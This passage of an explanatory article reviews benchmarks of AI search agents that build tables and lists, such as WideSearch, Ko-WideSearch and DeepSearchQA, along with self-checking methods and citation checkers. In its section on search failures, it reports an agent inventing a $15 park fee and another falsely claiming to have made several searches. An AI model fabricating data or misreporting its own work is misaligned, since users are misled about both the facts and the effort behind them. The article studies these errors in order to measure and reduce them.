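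People found the tasks hard too. Ten people worked alone on two questions each, with unlimited time and any tools, including AI assistants. They got four of the 20 tables (20%) completely right, but with so few tables, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Their row score of 69.2% and cell score of 82.4% are more informative, and both were far above those of any agent at the time.

The paper also says that several people who check each other's work can get nearly every table right. But the researchers made the reference lists through this kind of cross-checking, so the claim is closer to a description of their method than to a test result.

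The agents' recall was lower than their precision. For the Claude team, 68.6% of the cells it wrote were right, and these covered 60.5% of the reference cells. Wong and colleagues call insufficient recall the main bottleneck. Their own figures suggest that wrong answers were at least as big a problem. If the Claude team's recall had been as high as its precision, its cell score would still have been below 70%. Its row precision was only 42.3%, so more than half of the rows it did write were wrong in some way. (Badly formatted tables, which scored zero, account for part of this.)

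One likely reason for both problems is that the agents read very little. A single agent opened between one and six pages per task on average, besides the search engine's summaries, while people consulted 44.

Repeated attempts improved the scores for individual cells much more than those for whole tables. Wong and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2 up to 128 times on every question and kept the best result. Its cell score approached 80%, but none of the 128 tables was perfect for more than 80% of the questions. An ordinary user would do worse, because picking the best of 128 tables requires knowing the right answer.

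### How the searches failed

The paper illustrates the agents' typical mistakes with Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone. One question asked for the top five universities in each of five subject areas, along with their overall places in two rankings, their websites, application deadlines and application fees. The agent searched only for the top five in each subject. It had split the question by subject but not by column, so even a correct list of all 25 universities would have lacked most of the details.

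In another case, the agent gave up too early. The task was to find the economic growth of every country in sub-Saharan Africa over three years. The agent made one broad search, opened a World Bank page with figures for the region as a whole, and replied that it could not find the data "after several attempts", though Wong and colleagues list only one search. Searching for a single country would probably have led the agent to the right part of the site.

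Misread evidence is harder for a user to notice. When asked for the minimum grade average for a master's in civil engineering at Harvard, the agent ran a sensible search but took the figure it entered, 3.0 out of 4.0, from a University of Houston page. In the table, the figure looked as well supported as any other. As with the two films called *Trucker*, the fact was real but belonged to something else. To catch the error, a checker has to open the page and see which university it describes.

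The agent also guessed when a search found nothing. It could not find the June 2025 entrance fee for Everglades National Park, so it made up a fee of $15, which was less useful than leaving the cell blank.

Agents also failed in more mundane ways, by producing tables that the scoring program could not read, running out of room for the text they had collected, or refusing requests that were too large.

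### Right entries, wrong details

Jeong's test can show directly whether agents fail to find the entries or fail to fill in their details, which WideSearch cannot do because it has no separate membership score. The test has 228 Korean tables on subjects such as elections, sports seasons and the casts of television shows, with an average of 19 rows and about three attributes per row. Each of the 20 systems had one attempt per table and up to 30 rounds of searching and reading.

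For one question, the agents had to list every low-cost airline operating in Korea as of June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and number of aircraft. Many pages will name the nine airlines, but the current size of each fleet is probably on a separate page. The agents were much better at naming the items in such lists than at filling in the details of each one.

| System | Membership score | Attribute cells in matched rows | Row score | Table success |
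|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 75.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4% | 63.9% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.3% | 55.9% | 33.3% | 5.7% |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 44.0% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.4% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are effectively tied at the top, because scores vary between runs. When Jeong ran three of the systems repeatedly on 30 tables, their row scores had a standard deviation of up to four points.

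The gap between the membership score and the row score is much too large to be due to chance. It is clearest for Claude Opus 4.7, which failed to find the right entries (a membership score below 0.9) on 18% of the tables, found them but got at least one attribute wrong on 66%, and got everything right on 16%. Smaller models failed to find the right entries more often. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-Chat did so on about half of the tables.

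Wrong attributes also clustered in certain rows. With independent errors, fewer than 40% of GPT-5.5's rows would have been fully correct.

In a smaller rerun, GPT-5.5's precision and recall on the entries were almost equal, at 85% and 86%, so it was about as likely to add a wrong entry as to miss a right one. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) tested nine combinations of models and agent designs on WideSearch, and all nine still had lower recall than precision on both cells and rows. The length of the lists probably explains the difference. Jeong's longest table has 46 rows, and an agent is less likely to lose track of 46 entries than of 533.

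### Types of attribute

Jeong reran three systems (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini) to compare their accuracy on different kinds of attribute. They got 58% of dates right, 56% of names, 55% of numbers, 51% of choices from a fixed set such as "yes" or "no", and 49% of free-text answers. Jeong concludes that agents have most trouble with open-ended facts that they must find on a page and put into words.

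The differences between types of data are small, and the scoring could account for them. A year alone is enough to match a full date, and a number counts as right if it is within 5%, while free text has to match the wording of the reference list fairly closely. If 18% of the free-text cells marked wrong were actually right, free text would do as well as dates. More important, no type was safe, since even with the lenient rule for dates, about four in ten were wrong or missing.

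For a film list, the 5% tolerance would hide the difference between a film's runtimes in the cinema and on European video.

### More columns, more pages and longer lists

The test has three levels of difficulty. Easy tables typically have three columns, while hard ones have seven and cover combinations such as each team in each season. Averaged over all 20 systems, the row score falls from 43.5% on easy tables to 23.4% on hard ones. The membership score falls much less, from 79.3% to 73.1%.

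Individual cells are hardly more difficult to fill in the hard tables. The share of correct attribute cells falls only from 56.6% to 51.0%, partly because some agents failed to produce a readable table. The row score falls so far mainly because an error in any cell makes the whole row count as wrong, and each extra column adds another chance of error. Requesting two fewer columns should therefore give more rows without errors, but not much better values in the remaining columns.

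Whether a single page contains everything the table needs matters more. The average row score was 60.4% on the 27 tables that an agent could fill from one page and 32.3% on the other 201. Jeong warns that all 27 are easy tables, so the comparison partly reflects difficulty. But the published averages imply a row score of about 38% for the other 89 easy tables, which is still 22 points lower than for the single-page tables.

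For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 75% on the single-page tables, 54% on the other easy tables and 48% on the hard ones. The figure falls about 21 points when a table needs several pages instead of one, and only six more when it is a wide grid instead of a narrow table. The single-page tables may also be easier for other reasons, such as having better-known subjects. But the result fits the errors that Wong and colleagues describe, since each additional page is another chance to open the wrong one.

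The length of the list made almost no difference to the row score, which was 35.4% for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2% for 16 to 30 rows and 35.0% for longer ones. Jeong points out that many of the longest tables cover sports seasons, for which complete lists are easy to find. The test has no lists of several hundred entries, so the result can't be extended to them.

### Why more searching did not help

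The systems that searched most did worst. Qwen3.6-35B used the search tools an average of 66 times per table and Solar-Open-2-preview 57 times, compared with 33 for GPT-5.5 and 26 for Opus 4.8. Jeong infers that agents are limited by their ability to assemble and verify a table, not by how much they search.

Qwen3.6's results support the point about assembling. The model failed to deliver a readable table for 140 of the 228 questions. On one of them, it made 947 tool calls and then answered in prose, which scored zero. On the tables it did deliver, its row score averaged about 42%, better than GPT-5.4-mini, though those questions may have been easier. Solar-Open-2-preview also failed to deliver a readable table in more than a third of its answers. The two models that searched the most therefore scored low largely because of formatting failures.

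The comparison is also weak evidence of what would happen if a given model searched more. A model that can't find an answer will keep searching, so a high search count can be a result of difficulty. Settling the question would require running the same model with different search limits.

The more expensive model was somewhat more accurate. GPT-5.5 had a row score of 53.7% and cost about $0.87 per table, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a row score of 45.0% and cost about $0.23. The cheaper model may be good enough for someone who will check every cell anyway.

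### Does strict scoring exaggerate the errors?

To keep these scores from mostly measuring differences in wording, Jeong used a comparator, a program that decides whether two values are the same. It ignores units and separators in numbers, and accepts any name or place that contains the reference value or shares enough words with it. Jeong also used this program to build the reference lists, because a cruder one would have thrown out reliable columns. For example, it would have treated "1948–1960" and the same presidential term written with full dates as a disagreement between sources.

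The other precaution was a second round of scoring. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each name, place or piece of free text that the comparator had marked wrong meant the same as the reference value. This raised the row scores by 0.8 to 4.9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, rising from 45.0% to 49.9%.

So strict matching exaggerates the errors, but only slightly. Jeong also sorted 796 of the cells that the judge still considered wrong into types of factual error. About 41% named a different region or district, 34% named a different person or thing, and 21% gave a wrong value. The rest were in the wrong category.

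Strict matching lowers the best models' scores most. The judge accepted 35% of the cells that the comparator had rejected for GPT-5.5, compared with 9% for the weak model K-EXAONE. In one table, GPT-5.5 found all 12 cast members of a Korean dating show but got credit for only five rows. It had written "3 children" where the reference list had "yes", and "Seoul" instead of "Seoul, Korea". Only one of the rejected answers in the other seven rows named a different place. GPT-5.5's true row score is probably a few points above 53.7%, but the table of corrected row scores leaves it out, and nobody has published the figure.

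The second round could only raise scores, because the judge never looked at cells that the comparator had accepted. If the 5% tolerance let wrong numbers through, they still counted as correct. The judge did not review the rejected dates and numbers either.

The scores also count a blank cell the same as a wrong value. For one table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all eight of Korea's largest cities but left every population and most of the mayors blank. For another, Solar-Open-2-preview found all 16 districts but filled in 14 wrong populations. Neither model would get much credit for these rows, but a reader can see what is missing from the first table without checking a source.

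### Doubts about the reference lists

People compiled the reference lists for WideSearch by hand. Language models, mainly GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compiled those for Ko-WideSearch, and Jeong added automatic checks. A second agent compiled the entries again, and its list had to reach a membership score of at least 0.7 against the first. Another search looked up every attribute a second time, and Jeong removed any column in which fewer than 60% of the values agreed.

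These limits are rather loose. Two lists of 20 entries would pass with only 14 in common, and a column could be kept with up to 40% of its values in dispute. A native speaker checked a sample, but Jeong doesn't say how many errors were found. If even 5% of the attribute cells in the reference lists were wrong, a perfect agent would have a row score of only about 84%.

One table lists when each of the eight planets was discovered and by whom. The reference list has "ancient" for the planets that people have always been able to see, where the model A.X-4.0 gave "2000 BC" and "Babylonian astronomers". Jeong counts this as fabrication. The date is too precise, but Babylonian astronomers did record the planets very early, and it is hard to say what the right answer would be.

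GPT-5.4 helped build the tables, but it reproduced only 41.6% of the rows when it took the test. This is less serious than it sounds, because the model could choose questions to suit the information it found when building the tables, but had to answer fixed questions on the test. Several models scored 92% or more on membership, which they could hardly have done if the lists of entries were badly incomplete. There is no similar evidence that the attributes are reliable.

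Ko-WideSearch also has a single author, and it uses one search tool, one set of instructions and mainly Korean sources. Two thirds of its hard tables are about sports. Jeong works for Upstage, which makes Solar-Open-2-preview, but that model did poorly, so there is no sign of favouritism. The exact percentages may well change in another setup. The gap between the scores for cells and for complete rows is more certain, because it also appears on the hand-compiled tables of WideSearch.

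### Scores in 2026

Developers now use WideSearch to advertise their models, and they usually quote the cell score, which is higher than the row score. They call the cell score "item F1", but Jeong uses that name for the membership score.

The newest figures on a developer's own page come from the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2026, its Qwen team reported a cell score of 81.9% for Qwen3.8-Max, averaged over four runs, and listed Claude Fable 5 at 81.2%. The page has no result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, also reports a cell score in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Readers who want a row score on the same tables have to look in research on agent design, such as *SearchOS-V1* (2026).

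| System on WideSearch | Date | Cell score | Row score | Table success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of o3 agents | 2025 | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents | 2025 | 62.2% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| People working alone (20 tasks) | 2025 | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20% |
| Team of Kimi K2.5 agents | February 2026 | 79.0% | – | – |
| SearchOS | July 2026 | 80.3% | 56.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 72.9% | – | – |
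| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 81.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 81.9% | – | – |

The share of wrong or missing cells has roughly halved in about a year, and the best agents have nearly caught up with people working alone, though probably not on complete rows. SearchOS had almost the same cell score as the people, but its row score was 13 points lower, so its errors must have been spread over more rows. A table with scattered errors takes longer to correct. The size of this difference is uncertain because the human scores come from only 20 tasks.

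Small differences between the models' scores mean little. Qwen ran its own models in one agent program and Anthropic's in another, so a lead of 0.7 points could easily come from the setup. The judge also varies between papers. Wong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare cells, while *Web$hell* (October 2026), which also reports only the cell score, used a newer OpenAI model.

Another reason for caution is that Wong and colleagues have put all 200 questions and their reference tables online, where an agent might find them during a search or a developer might accidentally include them in training data. Nothing suggests that this explains the progress since 2025, but it could have contributed. To avoid this problem, Jeong releases the Korean tables only on request.

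### Dividing the work among several agents

A list that is too long for one agent can be divided among several. In the teams that Wong and colleagues tested, a main agent splits the question into parts, gives each part to another agent that searches independently, and combines the results. For the concert list, each agent could take one tour.

Dividing the work among a team raised the row score of all seven models by between two and seven points. Table success rose by two points at most. The teams made roughly two to four times as many searches, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from searching more.

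*Kimi K2.5* reports that dividing the work among a team of agents raised the model's cell score from 72.8% to 79.0% and let it work up to 4.5 times faster.

A badly designed team of agents can do worse than a single agent. *SearchOS-V1* compares several designs on WideSearch and on GISA, another test that includes tables. Its own team did best on both, but on GISA's tables two other teams had row scores of 52.1% and 45.3%, lower than the 58.1% of a simple single agent.

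Dividing a film list among several agents can make the data inconsistent. If one agent takes release years from IMDb and another from TMDB, the column will mix festival screenings with cinema releases, even though a source supports every cell. The main agent can prevent this by giving all the others the same definition of release year before they start.

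## Finding every entry and knowing when to stop

An agent that fills a table also has to decide which entries belong in it. This is hardest when no page lists them and the agent must check many candidates against several conditions. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests search agents on 900 questions from 17 fields. Some have a single answer, but many ask for every item that qualifies. The agent only has to name the items, so a mistake about an item's attributes matters only if it leads the agent to wrongly include or reject that item. The Google researchers had three reviewers try to answer each question without seeing the stored answer, and removed ambiguous questions.

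### Small countries with high vaccination rates

One question asks for all countries that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Countries with no immunization figure for that year do not count.

The World Bank publishes each of these three attributes for about 200 countries. Only about a dozen have a population in the right range, so a sensible agent starts with population and then looks up the other two figures for each of those countries. If the agent wrongly includes a country at the first step, the other two conditions may still rule it out, but the later steps can't recover a country it missed. The World Bank also revises past figures, so a country close to a limit can join or leave the list even if nobody made a mistake.

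Gupta and colleagues designed the questions to test three skills. An agent has to assemble a list from scattered sources, which is fairly easy here because one organization has all the figures. It also has to recognize duplicates. Eswatini, for example, has about 1.2 million people and appears in older sources as Swaziland, so an agent that combines several sources could count it twice. Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop searching, which the researchers consider perhaps the most important skill.

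### "Not found yet" and "does not exist"

The rule about missing figures shows why that decision is difficult. If the World Bank has no immunization figure for a country, the agent should leave the country out. If the figure exists but the page did not load, leaving the country out is an error. In both cases the agent has a country name without a number, and the list looks equally complete without that country. To distinguish the two cases, the agent has to open the table and check whether the cell is blank.

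An agent that has read every row of a table covering all countries knows that no other country qualifies. Many lists have no such source. No page covers every documentary about a certain strike, for example, so a search that finds nothing new only makes further entries less likely. Varied searches are stronger evidence, because ten searches with nearly the same words return nearly the same pages.

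This suggests two stopping rules. If a complete source exists, the agent should stop when it has gone through all of it. Otherwise, it should stop when several kinds of search, such as by year, by country and by the people involved, return only entries it already has.

*DeepSearchQA*, a page of results from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, includes a run that broke the first rule. The agent had to find the universities that were in the top 20 of the QS world ranking for 2021, the top 10 of its American ranking and the top 10 of its arts and humanities ranking. The three lists have 40 rows in total. The agent never searched separately for the American ranking, and it answered Harvard and Yale, missing Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. The only warning was the agent's stated confidence of 55%.

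### Why F1 is higher than the share of perfect lists

Gupta and colleagues sort the answers into four classes. A fully correct answer has every right item and no wrong ones. An answer with extras has every right item plus at least one wrong one. A partly correct answer has some but not all of the right items and may contain wrong ones, and a fully incorrect answer has no right items. The table shows six of the ten systems they tested. The partly correct share is 100% minus the other three shares.

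| System | Fully correct | All right items, plus extras | Partly correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% | 40.2 |
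| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 71.0% | 22.2 |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The Gemini agent's F1 is 16 points higher than its share of fully correct answers. The difference comes from the 24% of answers in the two middle classes, which earn partial credit in F1 and none in the strict score. Gupta and colleagues call this a "last mile problem" and attribute it to missed obscure items and wrong additions. The published figures imply that the answers in these two classes had an average F1 of about 0.66, which is roughly what an agent scores if it finds half the items and adds nothing wrong. Many of the reference lists are short, so even a nearly right answer can score this low. If a list has only two items, missing one is enough.

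Missing items were slightly more common than extra ones. The Gemini agent runs on Gemini 3 Pro (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*), so comparing the two gives some idea of what the agent adds. The agent gave fewer partly correct answers than the model alone (13.7% against 20.8%), but just as many with extra items. This is what one would expect if more searching mainly fills gaps and does little to remove wrong entries. However, Google also trained the agent specially for search, so the difference isn't purely the effect of searching longer.

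Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of extras, at 1.9%, but it rarely found all the right items. When it did, about 13% of its lists had extras, the same proportion as for the Gemini agent.

### Adding doubtful entries

Entries that don't belong in a list are typically close to the right answer, such as Pluto in a list of planets or Vermont in a list of states that border Maine. An agent may also add such entries in case they are correct. Gupta and colleagues write that F1 strictly penalizes agents that pad their lists with guesses, but this is true only of poor guesses.

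Suppose the correct list has five items, and an agent is sure of four and has narrowed the fifth down to two equally likely candidates. If it leaves out both, its F1 is 0.889. If it picks one, its F1 is either 1 or 0.8, which averages 0.900. If it lists both, its F1 is 0.909. Listing both gives the best expected F1, but the list can never be fully correct, whereas picking one makes it fully correct half the time. Training an agent for F1 will therefore tend to produce longer lists than training it for fully correct ones. For a user, listing both is probably the most helpful answer, as long as the agent marks them as doubtful.

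### An estimate, a spreadsheet and a skipped condition

Gupta and colleagues describe three failures by the two best systems. One task was to find which EU country without a Mediterranean coast moved the least freight in 2022 by air, sea, inland waterway, rail and road combined, among those that used all five. The Gemini agent worked out which countries qualified but could not find all the tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly. But it labelled the figures as estimates, so a reader could see which part of the answer to check.

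Another question was which major American airports had risen in the punctuality rankings from 2023 to 2024 and had a share of on-time arrivals within a certain range. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that supposedly had all the data, replied that it could not open it, and stopped. The Gemini agent came across the same data, went on to other sources, and got part of the list. The partial list earns a better score, but a user with a spreadsheet program may be better off with GPT-5 Pro's reply, which points to the file, than with a list that doesn't show what is missing.

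For the last of the three, GPT-5 Pro had to name the botanists who had papers in one section of the Sherardian Library but had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. It found all the botanists but did not remove the professors. The researchers classify this as a failure to stop at the right point. It looks more like the model skipped a condition, the same fault as listing *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* among the films Kubrick directed.

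### Letting the same model search for longer

Jeong found that the systems that searched most did worst, but Jeong was comparing different models. In August 2026, OpenRouter ran each model with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns using a search engine called Parallel. The table shows the share of fully correct answers at each limit.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
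| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.0% | 51.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.5% | 49.5% | 63.0% |

All four models improved greatly with each increase. (The number of questions varied between runs, but the gains are too large for that to matter much.) So more searching does help a given model, but it gets expensive. Raising Opus 5's limit from 1 turn to 5 added 23 points for an extra $0.62 per question, while raising it from 5 to 25 added 19 points for another $2.58. Even with 25 turns, almost a quarter of its answers were incomplete or had extra entries.

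Raising the limit doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps taken by two agents on about 400 questions from four tests. The agent running GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 174 questions, compared with 18 for MiroThinker-30B, a model with downloadable weights. On the test where GPT-5-mini most often stopped early (75 of 100 questions), it answered 41% correctly, while MiroThinker answered 73% correctly.

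These tests mostly use questions with one answer, but Yu and colleagues note that models often stop early on questions that require every item or a count. Another model, GPT-5, labeled the runs, and its labels may be too harsh. At least 22 of GPT-5-mini's right answers on that test came from runs that GPT-5 had marked as faulty.

Persistence was not enough either. MiroThinker wrote poor search queries on 79 questions, often repeating nearly the same one, and on 50 it overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. Yu and colleagues recommend an explicit check of what the agent has covered before it can stop. In the QS question, such a check would have shown that one of the three rankings was still missing.

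The program around a model also affects when it stops searching. Li (2026) explains in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* how Anthropic runs its models on DeepSearchQA and a similar test. The program gives the model a limit on the total text it may produce, so that it can pace itself instead of stopping early. When the record of a long search grows too large, the program replaces it with a summary that must repeat the original question word for word. Without that requirement, the model often asks the user to restate the question.

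### Eight attempts at the same list

Repeating the whole search makes it more likely that at least one of the resulting lists is fully correct, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one, as with the best of 128 tables in WideSearch. Gupta and colleagues report that the Gemini agent's share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. They don't explain how they chose among the attempts, but Haas and Basu Mallick describe the comparison, on a subset of 200 questions, as "pass@8 vs. pass@1". Pass@8 normally means that a question counts as solved if any of the eight attempts is right, so the 85.7% is almost certainly the share of questions for which at least one of eight lists matched the answer key.

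The figures are still useful because they show how often the agent repeats its failures. When one attempt failed, a second also failed about 78% of the time, and all eight attempts failed on one question in seven. If each attempt had an independent 67.2% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would be right 89% of the time, and at least one of eight almost always.

Comparing two attempts can help even without an answer key. The published figures imply that both lists were right for about 60% of the questions, exactly one for 15% and neither for 25%. When only one is right, the lists differ, so the user knows that something is wrong and can start by checking the entries that appear in only one list. When the lists are identical, they are right at least 70% of the time. That minimum assumes that two wrong lists always match. Wrong lists will often differ, because a list can go wrong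 in many ways, so the true figure is probably much higher. But an agent that relies on the same incomplete page both times will leave out the same entries.

Merging eight attempts at a list by keeping every entry that appears in any of them will find more of the correct entries, but it will also keep the incorrect ones from all eight.

### Limits of the test and later scores

The test scores only the final list, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful search. Web pages also change. The page that answers a question about 2023 figures can disappear or stop showing the answer, so the questions will need regular review.

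Google built the test, and its own agent came first. Kaggle, a Google company, ran the evaluation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also took the test, compared answers with the key. The agent led GPT-5 Pro by less than one point in fully correct answers, with margins of error of about three, so the two are effectively tied on that measure. GPT-5 Pro more often got nothing right, and that difference is clearer.

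The Claude models' low scores probably have a lot to do with how they were set up. Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 40.2, while by June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, listed Opus 4.8 at 93.1. Some of that difference must be progress. But Li writes that outside tests often give lower scores because of their configuration, and Gupta and colleagues do not describe the tools each model had.

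According to LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA*, Moonshot AI reported an even higher F1 of 95.0 for Kimi K3 in July but did not disclose its test set-up. If Kimi K3's errors followed the same pattern as the Gemini agent's, about nine in ten of its answers would be fully correct. Kaggle's own leaderboard had changed much less. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) shows the original Gemini agent still in first place on April 23, two days after Google announced the agent's replacements (Haas and Tadepalli, *Deep Research Max*, 2026).

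The best outside figure is OpenRouter's 77.0% for Opus 5, measured on 745 of the 900 questions. OpenRouter used the original judge and the strict rule, so the figure is roughly comparable with the Gemini agent's 66.1%. It may understate what Opus 5 can do, because the models in these runs read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages.

It could also be too high, because the questions, like those of WideSearch, are public. They have been public since December 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data. The card covers two other search tests but not DeepSearchQA, and there seem to be no published DeepSearchQA results for the models released later in the autumn.

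## Models that check their own lists

A model can check each entry in a list it has written instead of searching for the whole list again. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model do this entirely from memory. Their model, Llama 65B, is long out of date, but they counted the right and wrong entries before and after the check, so their results show how many right entries it lost as well as how many wrong ones it removed.

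### Chain-of-Verification

In this method, the model drafts a list, writes questions to test the entries, answers them, and then revises the list. In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The checking question is where she was born, and the answer is Chicago, so her name should be removed.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several versions on 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" They took the correct names from Wikidata, a public database.

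| Version | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Check with the draft in view | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Draft hidden, questions answered one by one | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The best version doubled the precision, mostly by making the lists shorter. Over all 56 questions, the drafts had about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones, and the revised lists had 21 and 38. The check removed about ten wrong names for every right one, but it still removed more than a third of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss of right names relatively small, which is fair only in comparison with the number of wrong names removed. Recall was negligible before and after the check, because Wikidata typically has about 600 correct names per question, and asking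 about listed names can't reveal missing ones.

Checking removed a smaller share of correct facts when the model wrote short biographies. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, while the share that were correct rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. Each biography had roughly nine correct facts both before and after checking, but the number of wrong ones fell by half. This version added a step in which the model explicitly compared each answer with the draft.

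### Why the checker should not see the draft

A model that has its draft in view while it answers the checking questions tends to repeat the draft's mistakes, and this version has the lowest precision of the three checks in the table. Question wording matters for the same reason. On a harder set of lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested, though they give only a few examples.

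Checking from memory can work because models sometimes get a fact right only when asked about it separately, as with the area of Maricopa County. About 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

Even when the model answered the checking questions one at a time and without the draft, the revised lists still had 27% as many wrong names as the drafts. That is more than one might expect, because a model that doesn't know where a politician was born could guess any of hundreds of cities, and should seldom guess the one in the original question. One plausible explanation is that the model answered "Boston" again for the same reason it had connected the person with Boston in the draft. The final step may also have ignored some of the answers.

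Hiding the draft can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so the model can only guess again. If it learned a wrong runtime, it will probably repeat it. In the biography test, the checked version of Llama did better than Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, on common facts but worse on very rare ones.

### Checkers that search

Later tools look for evidence outside the model. SAFE, which *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes along with several successors, splits an answer into individual facts, searches the web for each one and judges whether the results support it. FaStFact saves money by skipping the search for claims the model is confident about, which is risky because it misses confident errors. FaStFact also reads longer passages, since the short excerpts in search results often lack the evidence.

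Splitting an answer into individual claims can remove the details that identify what each claim is about. The checker may then confirm a runtime for the wrong film called *Trucker*. Some tools therefore rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. For a cell in a film list, the rewritten claim would need to include the film's year or director.

The older tools check claims one at a time or in fixed stages. *EAVer* (2026) instead trains a single model to check a whole answer, grouping related claims and reusing evidence it has already found. This should work well for lists, because one filmography can confirm the release years of twenty films.

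Accuracy figures for such checkers can hide how many errors they miss. In *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, people labelled 82 of 100 sample claims as supported by their sources and only 5 as unsupported. A checker that approved everything would get 94% of those 87 claims right and miss every error. *DEER* therefore also tested its checker on deliberately falsified claims. The checker got more than 88% of these right, so it may have missed up to 12%. It could miss more of the errors that models make naturally, because those already seem plausible.

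Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, come closest to testing the cells of a table. They had models judge whether 13,530 single facts, such as whom a person married, were correct, first from memory and then with web pages retrieved for each fact. The web pages helped sometimes, but not consistently, and made checking more expensive. The models with downloadable weights in this test were small, so a current search agent would probably do better. But a checker that relies on the wrong page can reject a correct cell.

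The set-up also makes a large difference. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models chose between two long factual answers. Changes such as a different prompt moved GPT-4o's agreement with the correct choices from 63% to 78%. Adding a search-based fact-checker improved every set-up the researchers tried.

None of these tools checks for missing entries. To find them, a second agent has to compile the list again from the question alone, as in Jeong's checks on the reference tables.

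Models' verdicts can reduce the work of checking facts even when they are unreliable. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use the combined verdicts of several models only to decide which facts to sample for checking, so a wrong verdict doesn't determine whether a fact is counted as correct.

### Matching references to catalogues

References are easier to check automatically because catalogues list most published works. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model only to split a reference into title, authors, journal and year. An ordinary program then compares these details with the closest records in Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, so the result doesn't depend on how plausible the reference looks. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a similar tool that searches three databases.

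In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of the references, 33 were invented or had serious errors, and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Bad references missed | False alarms (of 71 sound references) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 47% |
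| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker and CheckIfExist caught almost all the bad references but also flagged about half of the sound ones. The references HalRef flagged were no more likely to be bad than references picked at random, and 32% of all the references were bad. The test may be unfair to HalRef, which is built for papers in the format of one group of conferences. It was also small, and 65 of the references came from a single document.

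False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If only 5 of 100 references were bad, RefChecker would flag about 53 at these rates, and 48 of them would be sound. Badalova and Mayr attribute such mistakes to faulty extraction from PDF files, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. In the first step of their audit, they found no match for 4.9% of references, more than ten times the share they finally attributed to language models in most of their collections.

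A tool with many false alarms and few missed errors is still useful to someone who will look up every flagged reference, but it would be a poor choice for deleting references automatically.

### Agreement between repeated answers

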